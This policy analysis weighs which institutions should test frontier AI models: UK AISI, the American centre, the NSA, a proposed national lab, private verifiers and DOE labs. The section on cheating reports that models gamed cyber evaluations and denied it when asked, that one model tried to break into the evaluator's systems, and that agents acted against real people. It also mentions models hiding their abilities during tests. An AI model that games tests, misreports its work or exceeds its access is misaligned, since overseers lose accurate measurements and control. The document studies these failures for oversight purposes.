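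UK AISI has agreements or joint statements with bodies in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Australia. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to exchange staff, research and access. In 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. UK AISI's own tests found that other recent models with downloadable weights lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Any country can use this estimate of the lag to plan its defences.

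The institute's mission is broader than supporters suggest. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, including fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It has since studied political persuasion, voice cloning and whether AI makes office workers more productive. These subjects are worth studying, but an institute with 100 technical staff can't add many more without taking people away from work on frontier models.

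### Catching models that cheat

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, about a flaw that could affect any host's results. A cyber evaluation is meant to measure how well a model can hack. If the model instead gets the answer from the computers that run the test, its score no longer measures that ability.

The institute looked for cheating by five frontier models in cyber tests. Its researchers built a monitor to search records of the models' actions, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. They then tried it on examples of cheating already identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed.

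A hypothetical example shows why this last step matters. If people have found 50 cases and the monitor flags 40 of them, it misses one in five, so 80 flagged attempts in total would suggest about 100 real ones. The institute warned that its monitor may have missed some attempts and presented its results as lower bounds.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute found cheating in each of its cyber capability evaluations.

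In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model kept trying to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage and leaked no information.

The study covers only five models and only cyber tests, so it can't show how often models cheat at chemistry or at ordinary work. It is still useful evidence for choosing a host, because the researchers needed access to frontier models, detailed records and experience of how AI agents behave, but not knowledge of how a weapon works. A laboratory with excellent weapons scientists and no such researchers could have accepted the inflated scores as accurate.

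The institute's own containment then failed more seriously. In August it disclosed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the NCSC, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

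A supporter of the laboratories could fairly argue that people who handle plutonium would have thought harder about containment. That may be true, but a closed network would also have changed the test, because the agents could not have used the tools a real attacker has. Developers had similar accidents that year. The incident still weakens the idea that AI expertise is enough to run these tests safely.

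### The American institute

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it began work the following year. Like UK AISI, it is an office inside a government department. Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

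The centre kept testing models and gained better access to them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide models before release, including versions with few or no safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024, and that the TRAINS task force would oversee the tests and concentrate on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The agreements are voluntary, as in Britain.

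In one published evaluation, the centre compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine well-known public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and on a private test called PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. Public benchmarks are cheap and easy for others to check, but models may have seen the questions in training.

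DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that CAISSI developed with Scale AI, avoids this problem by keeping its questions private. Experts prepared 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising substances, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that either an ordinary chemist or a poisoner might ask.

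Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50 per cent of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. The models' danger ratings for the questions often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but FedScoop reports that they found no such pattern.

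That last result is probably more useful to the government than the accuracy scores, which cannot measure uplift on their own. The result suggests that the models can't reliably match their caution to the danger, a problem developers could work on.

DualChem also shows how CAISSI makes up for its small size. CAISSI worked with Scale under a CRADA, in which Scale contributed staff who specialise in building evaluations and the government chose the subject. They announced the partnership in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later. Such a partner has its own interests, and the AI developer Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, so CAISSI has to be sure that no developer sees the questions.

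### Small and easy to disrupt

The most serious objection to a dedicated institute is that politicians can easily disrupt it, as they did several times in 2026. In April the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the American centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall while he was still being brought in. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal battle with the administration over military uses of its models.

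One of the main arguments for a dedicated AI safety institute is that it is supposed to be good at recruiting people from AI research. Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a developer. If they can lose their jobs at the institute over a quarrel with that developer, other researchers may be reluctant to join, which undermines the argument.

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. He had run DOE's Office of Science, which oversees ten national laboratories, during the first Trump administration. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, would run the centre until a successor arrived, according to Axios' *Scoop*. By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

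These problems are worse for a small office. A national laboratory with thousands of employees can lose a director and carry on much as before, but a small office has fewer senior people to keep projects moving. Potential recruits also have more reason to wonder whether it will exist in two years.

Defenders of the institute can reply that the work continued. The agreements with three more developers came within weeks of the Burns affair. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, the month Fall resigned, and DualChem followed in October. This shows that a technical staff can keep producing results while its leadership changes, though it doesn't prove that the disruption was harmless, since nobody knows what the centre would have done with a settled director.

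They can also point out that Congress could fix part of the problem. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent unit of NIST, and the SAFE AI Act draft would give it real powers. A law could protect the centre's existence and perhaps give its director a fixed term. But it would not ensure that the White House appoints a good director, and greater powers would give politicians more reason to interfere. The laboratories have some protection of a different kind, because their scientists work for operating contractors and don't answer directly to a cabinet secretary.

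### Why the British institute has been more stable

UK AISI has survived a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister. Even if its design explains this, the United States has little to copy, because the two countries' institutes are very similar on paper. Both are offices inside a department, without their own statute or any power to demand a model, and the executive could reorganise either of them without asking the legislature.

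One British advantage is a four-year budget plan. It is a fairly weak safeguard, because DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between programmes. The original plan would have cut the institute's budget by 9 per cent and then frozen it, with no increase for inflation. The extra £120 million came in October 2026, when AI was high on the government's agenda.

The signs of political support are much stronger. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, and called it "a global asset". Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, used to advise Sunak, a Conservative, on AI, and the Labour government has kept him in the job. The American administration dropped its nominee after learning who had previously employed them.

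That same week the two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs and had it published the same day. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records. The warning suited his plan to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, but a prime minister who wanted to hear less about AI risk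 could have kept the letter private.

Britain has also handled departures more calmly. Jade Leung, who helped build the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons. The government made her vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Good management probably helped, and so did the institute's reputation, since breaking up a team that developers and foreign governments want to work with would be damaging for ministers.

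Closeness to ministers may have made UK AISI less attentive to Parliament. In a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute did appear before the committee on 13 October, the same day as four developers (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

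On balance, political support explains UK AISI's stability better than its design does. No British government hostile to its work has yet taken office, so nobody knows how the institute would fare under one. If Congress wants a dedicated institute that can survive a hostile administration, it will have to provide legal protections that UK AISI has never had.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | National laboratories |
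|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of a government department, no statute of its own | Office within NIST, no statute of its own | Government-owned; contractors run 16 of the 17 as FFRDCs |
| Money | £60m a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120m added in 2026 | Up to $10m in its first year | $24bn in operating costs for all work (fiscal 2023) |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Small team, with specialists from other agencies through TRAINS | About 75,000 for all work |
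| Model access | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Voluntary agreements with five developers, some covering models without safeguards | Through NIST under the 2024 memorandum, or by separate agreement |
| Clearances | Works with defence and intelligence bodies | Some cleared staff, with DOE for classified nuclear tests | Many cleared staff, including people with access to Restricted Data |
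| Publications | Frequent papers, open-source tools and a regular trends report | Selected model assessments, and DualChem with Scale | Extensive open science, but classified test results stay within government |

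## The case for a security agency, a new research centre or private verifiers

The NSA is much harder to disrupt than a small institute, which a quarrel over one director can unsettle. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its compound in Fort Meade, Maryland, and the government already relies on the agency to judge how well new models can hack. Some people who want neither DOE nor a small institute in charge would build on that role. Others would set up a new research centre with freer hiring rules, or license private companies to check the models.

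### A security agency

President Trump gave the NSA its role in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

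The order also called for a voluntary framework for access. If a developer finished a covered model on 1 March, for example, government testers could have exclusive access until 31 March. The developer would then give access to "trusted partners", such as banks and power companies, which could use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The public would get access after that.

Section 3 rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models, but the government has other ways to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials have rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's checks to "a secret regulatory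 regime". A developer that declines the voluntary tests may therefore still be subject to government control.

Section 3 gives tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and requires them to consult the White House and NIST. It does not name DOE, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate". A presidential memorandum signed three days later names the Secretary of Energy as one of several officials who should help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. This would mostly mean protecting models from theft and sabotage, although the Congressional Research Service thinks it could include some joint testing.

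The best argument for the NSA is that it knows what real attacks look like. Its staff break codes and get into foreign networks, using mostly secret tools. If a model finds a new way into a power company's network, they can compare the method with what the best human attackers already do, while a civilian tester can compare it only with what is publicly known. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models. This is too strong, since CAISI and DOE also test models, but it may be close to the truth for the most advanced cyberattacks.

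That expertise doesn't extend to every danger. The order's threshold covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological virus. The order also doesn't provide for alignment research. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security. The Service also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find every risk. Collecting details of many companies' models in federal systems would give spies an attractive target.

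A bigger objection is that outsiders can't check the NSA's work. The government has not published the framework it finished in August, and the White House official who announced it did not explain how the government would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Such mistakes are likely, as the cheating in the British institute's cyber tests showed. The institute published that case, so other testers can learn from it. If models cheat in the NSA's tests, its staff may notice, but nobody outside the agency will be able to.

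### How the NSA handled a dangerous discovery

A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 gives some idea of how a security agency treats a result it would rather keep quiet. Starting that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but VandeHei reports that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

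The NSA asked AI companies to pause AI-powered cryptography work. Anthropic has held back such work since October, and Google nearly stopped its own in November, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' sources say OpenAI paused too, though VandeHei was not sure every company had complied. The public learned of the request only in December, from the press.

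The NSA and several technology companies had already warned on 2 December that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than experts had believed. The agency published advice on moving to newer encryption, sooner than even the developers had expected. Google and Mozilla sped up their own upgrades, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. At the same time, the NSA was trying to stop further research into how to break encryption.

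This is a reasonable way to handle a weakness in encryption, because a published attack would help criminals at once, while replacing the encryption takes time. Intelligence officials also feared China would steal the work from the developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who should see such research and when.

Pausing also risks letting foreign developers catch up. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up well over half of the lead. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

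The NSA is considering stricter rules under which it may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and ask for a first look at any important finding. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own results. Geo News could not say whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

Giving the NSA a first look would create a conflict of interest, because the agency spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that endangers a bank's customers may also help the agency read a foreign government's messages. The NSA would know about the weakness before the people who could repair it, and would have a reason to delay telling them. Its December warning is some evidence that it takes defence seriously, but nobody outside the government can tell how much it held back.

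Most results about AI models are less dangerous to publish than a method of breaking encryption. If testers learn that a model hides its abilities when a task looks like a test, other developers need to know so that they can check their own models for the same behaviour. An agency that keeps results secret by default would delay such warnings, which is a strong reason not to give it alignment research.

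### A new research centre at Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists would rather create a new institution, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). Despite its name, NAIL would be an FFRDC under the Department of Commerce, not a DOE laboratory. It would study how to measure and evaluate AI models, develop the methods behind international standards, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and advise on which AI technologies need export controls. It would also work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), robustness and control, so it could host alignment research as well as testing.

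Hiring is the main argument for NAIL. According to the Federation, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of most federal employees, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. As an FFRDC, NAIL would be largely free of federal pay limits. It probably still couldn't match the companies' pay, but it could offer time for basic research and the freedom to publish. The Federation notes that many leading researchers have looked for university posts despite the much lower pay, which suggests that they value this freedom.

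The Federation's proposed prototype, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full centre to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

This is roughly $186,000 per person, and at NAIL the same sum would have to cover computers and offices as well as pay. It would not be enough to hire many senior researchers at close to industry rates. A centre with 200 well-paid people and good computers might do better AI research than one with 700, though it could cover fewer subjects.

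Federal procurement rules would first require Commerce to show that existing sources can't effectively meet its research need, that the government has enough in-house expertise to judge the centre's work, that funding will be reasonably steady, and that the operator will be autonomous and free of organizational conflicts of interest.

The requirement about existing sources directly concerns the national laboratories. The Federation argues that laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up science, and do not test frontier models in the way Commerce needs. That fairly describes most of their AI work today. But if Congress passed S. 2938 and DOE built a large testing programme, Commerce would find it much harder to show that it needed its own centre. Whichever department moves first could therefore make the other's plan look like duplication.

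Judging NAIL's work may be harder than the Federation suggests. The Federation expects CAISSI to do it, so NAIL would depend on a small office that lost two directors in four months of 2026. Creating NAIL wouldn't avoid CAISSI's problems, so supporters of NAIL would have to strengthen both organisations.

The process is also slow. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, get the plan through a White House review, choose a contractor and sign an agreement. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which NIST sponsors, took 17 months from its first notice in April 2013 to its operating contract in September 2014, and the Federation says 12 to 18 months is typical. If Commerce published its first notice in January 2027, NAIL would open between January and July 2028, and would then need time to hire people and reach agreements with developers. The Federation thinks TACK could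 show results sooner.

Another weakness is that NAIL would both help American companies sell AI abroad and look for dangers in their models. These aims often fit together, as the Federation argues, because foreign customers want models that a trustworthy body has tested. But if NAIL found a serious flaw in a popular American model just before a trade negotiation, its sponsor would have a reason to want the report delayed.

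### Existing defence centres as a check on the NSA

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a quicker option that would use existing FFRDCs. The Defense Department would appoint some of its own centres to assess the NSA's evaluations from outside. The suggested centres, none of which belongs to DOE, are parts of the non-profits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, along with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute.

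These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity. They also don't depend on developers for funding, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The Federation compares the plan to FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines the product and government officials make the final decision. The Federation admits that the extra step would take time and money.

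The plan would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the assessors, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre. An assessor might therefore hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was badly designed. Even so, a second team with clearances would make it more likely that technical errors were noticed, and the government could start the plan within months.

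The same paper recommends choosing trusted partners more openly. Early access to a powerful model is valuable because a bank, for example, can use it to repair its software before attackers have the same tool. The executive order sets no public criteria for who qualifies. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA.

### Licensed private verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers think the government should write the rules and let companies do the technical work. Their main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

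The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations. Only developers that have gross revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years would have to retain one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would judge whether its safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving weapons, unsupervised crimes by a model, or loss of control causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

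A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have three days to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The verifier could not stop a release, but the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary view, or for 90 days after a full written finding, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking such an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, hopes for "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, makes the same complaint as supporters of the laboratories, that oversight relies on developers' own disclosures. The case for a market, rather than a single public tester, is that companies can pay industry salaries, specialise and try different methods. A verifier that missed obvious dangers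 could also lose its licence and be replaced, whereas a government department rarely closes an office for doing poor evaluations.

But private verifiers would have few customers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the rule would apply to only about five companies. If three verifiers shared five clients, at least one verifier would have at most one client, and it would find it hard to deliver bad news because losing that client could end the business. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so regulation could only shrink the market. The bill would also require annual compliance audits of a wider group of developers, which might bring the same firms more work.

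Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raised this worry about a similar plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require the country to build a new profession of assessors from nothing, and Khan argued that with so few developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Khan also pointed out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would still have to weigh that risk against a model's benefits. Two competent firms could reach opposite answers, and the developer might hire the more lenient one.

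Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version keeps the verifiers but would no longer override stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private verifiers, but Hashim and colleagues report that developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. Private firms would supply the evidence for the regulator's decision. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government staff would do the testing instead.

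Developers may need private assessors before Congress passes legislation. The White House's task force on superintelligence, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline creates some demand for auditors, but they will start work without a federal licensing system. The July bill would give Commerce 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules.

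### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

| | NSA | National AI Laboratory | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, from existing budgets | Taxpayers, mainly through Commerce | Presumably the developer, which retains the verifier |
| Who chooses the assessor | The president, through an executive order | Commerce, which selects the operating contractor | The developer, from firms that Commerce has licensed |
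| Who can publish | The government, though the benchmark is classified | The centre's researchers, within limits on secret and proprietary material | Redacted annual audits become public; Commerce oversees the verifiers' continuing assessments |

Public money keeps an assessor independent of the developers, but it can run out. The NSA has to do its new work within existing budgets, and NAIL would need Congress to fund it every year. Fees from developers would be steadier, since the law would require the largest companies to keep a verifier while they remained above the threshold.

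Under the FRONTIER Act, letting developers choose their verifiers is more dangerous than having them pay for the work. Congress could keep the fees but have the Commerce Department assign each developer a verifier, perhaps for three years at a time. A verifier could then deliver a harsh assessment without losing the client. Under the current bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. Those reports might expose a problem, but only after several models had gone on sale.

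NAIL would clearly be better placed to publish its work than the NSA or private verifiers. The NSA may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the government. Verifiers would see much confidential material that they could not publish, and a firm that invented a better test might prefer to sell it. NAIL's researchers would have the usual academic reasons to publish their methods, including the ones that failed. Publication matters most for alignment research, because few people outside the developers can study large models and they need to know what others have already tried.

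## Which tests need secrets, clearances and closed facilities

Some nuclear evaluations of AI models involve information that only people with security clearances may see. Many supporters of the national laboratories think tests of dangerous models often can't be public for this reason. The need for secrecy is much less obvious for biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control, where developers, private firms and civilian institutes already run tests and publish results.

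People in this debate use the word "secret" for three different things. Classified information is secret by law, and anyone who handles it needs a clearance. An unreleased model is a commercial secret, which a contract and good computer security can protect. Advice on growing a virus may be too dangerous to publish even though it isn't classified. Tests that involve commercial secrets or dangerous biology need careful staff and locked facilities, but not security clearances.

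### Nuclear weapons

Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

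The best-known court case on this rule came in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and DOE employees for an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, to be published in the magazine *The Progressive*. Morland used public information, but DOE argued that the article combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together. A federal judge, with some hesitation, blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after other publications printed similar material, so the higher courts never ruled on whether it could stop such an article.

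Language models do something close to what Morland did, combining many public documents into one clear explanation. Zhang and Henderson therefore think a model could produce Restricted Data even if its training data contained no secrets. If the public could retrieve such information from a model's downloadable weights, the weights themselves might count as secret. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer can't take back published weights but can still filter what a model tells people if it keeps the weights private.

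The rule also makes it hard for developers to check their own work. Their engineers usually can't tell whether a model's account of weapon design is right. A weapons designer at Los Alamos could tell, but might not be allowed to say, because confirming a correct guess can reveal the secret.

In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on nuclear and radiological questions without using classified information or Restricted Data. It acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process" and said that a comprehensive evaluation would require DOE's help.

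### What NNSA did with Anthropic

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, in a Top Secret cloud environment that Anthropic prepared with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic thought this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

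The secure cloud let NNSA's experts ask questions they could not have typed into an ordinary chatbot, because a good question about weapon design may be as secret as the answer. But Anthropic's engineers then had to make Claude safer, presumably without seeing the most revealing parts of the tests.

After a year of testing, NNSA got around this by writing a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically.

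The two sides then had to check the classifier, but NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

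In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

By then the classifier was also monitoring a portion of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well on real conversations, but published no figures for its performance on them.

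The partnership showed that cleared experts can help a company without giving all its engineers clearances. It also depended on good relations between the company and the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military uses, including weapons and surveillance (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later DOE was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of Claude (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The dispute had put the country's best-known nuclear test of an AI model in doubt.

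### What 300 prompts can show

A classifier that makes no false alarms in a test may still make many in use. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of *n* such prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate after a test with no false alarms in *n* harmless prompts.

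Anthropic did not say how many of its prompts were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. Roughly 80 of the 300 prompts were therefore harmless, which puts the upper bound on the rate of wrongly flagged harmless prompts at about 3.7 per cent.

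Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, it would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations, so about one in 390 flagged conversations would be concerning. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations, and nearly half of the flagged conversations would be concerning.

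The test is consistent with either rate. The true rate could be far below 3.7 per cent, but Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a mistake to show that it was below 0.01 per cent. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like those in the test, and the Middle East cases show how real conversations can differ.

A bigger test of false alarms would need very little secrecy. Anyone can write harmless questions about reactors, cancer treatment or arms control, and Anthropic could produce thousands without NNSA. Anthropic would need cleared experts for the harmful prompts, and for borderline questions where only someone who knows the secret can tell how close the user is getting to it.

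### Doubts about the nuclear danger

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, with a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

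Phillips and Morland count against this argument, because both reached secret information using public sources. But Khlaaf could still be right about Claude. NNSA knows how much useful help the early models gave, but it has not told the public. Its findings would support Khlaaf if Claude was hopeless at weapon design, or the laboratories if it was alarmingly good.

Lack of knowledge may also not be what stops people from building nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops on this in 2025 with a disarmament centre in Vienna. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for an attacker is getting nuclear material, such as a few kilograms of plutonium. The experts at the workshops were most worried about theft of material and sabotage that causes a large release of radiation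 from a nuclear site.

Evaluators can study both dangers without knowing how a weapon works, which matters for the choice of host. They could test whether a model can piece together the layout of an imaginary power station from public documents, plan a way past its guards, or write a convincing message to trick an employee. The Forum wants evaluations that use no sensitive or classified information.

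That may be too optimistic. The Forum speaks for developers, who would probably rather run their own tests than wait for the government's. It also says that much of the information about how real sites protect themselves is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for developers to design good tests. An evaluator who doesn't know what the guards at a plutonium store do can't easily judge whether a model's plan would beat them. Some of these tests would therefore need people with clearances, but security specialists could do much of the work, and Idaho National Laboratory might be as useful as Los Alamos.

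Even so, the Forum's findings weaken the link between knowledge of weapon design and nuclear danger. If the main obstacle is getting nuclear material, a model's disclosure of a secret warhead detail would be illegal but might not bring anyone much closer to a bomb. NNSA should still check for such disclosures, since they might be very useful to a foreign government that already has the material.

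### Biology at Los Alamos

The most informative biology test by a national laboratory needed no secret information. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced an evaluation of whether AI could help people with practical work in biology. OpenAI planned to have experts and novices use GPT-4o, which could process images and speech, on safe tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones.

The finished study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never done bench biology and randomly divided them into two groups. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

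All participants had three days to put a ring of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, grow them and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Scientists supervised for safety, gave some help to people who were stuck, and allowed a second attempt. Afterwards they tested for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weight.

| Result | o1 and internet | Internet only |
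|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and the instrument detected proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

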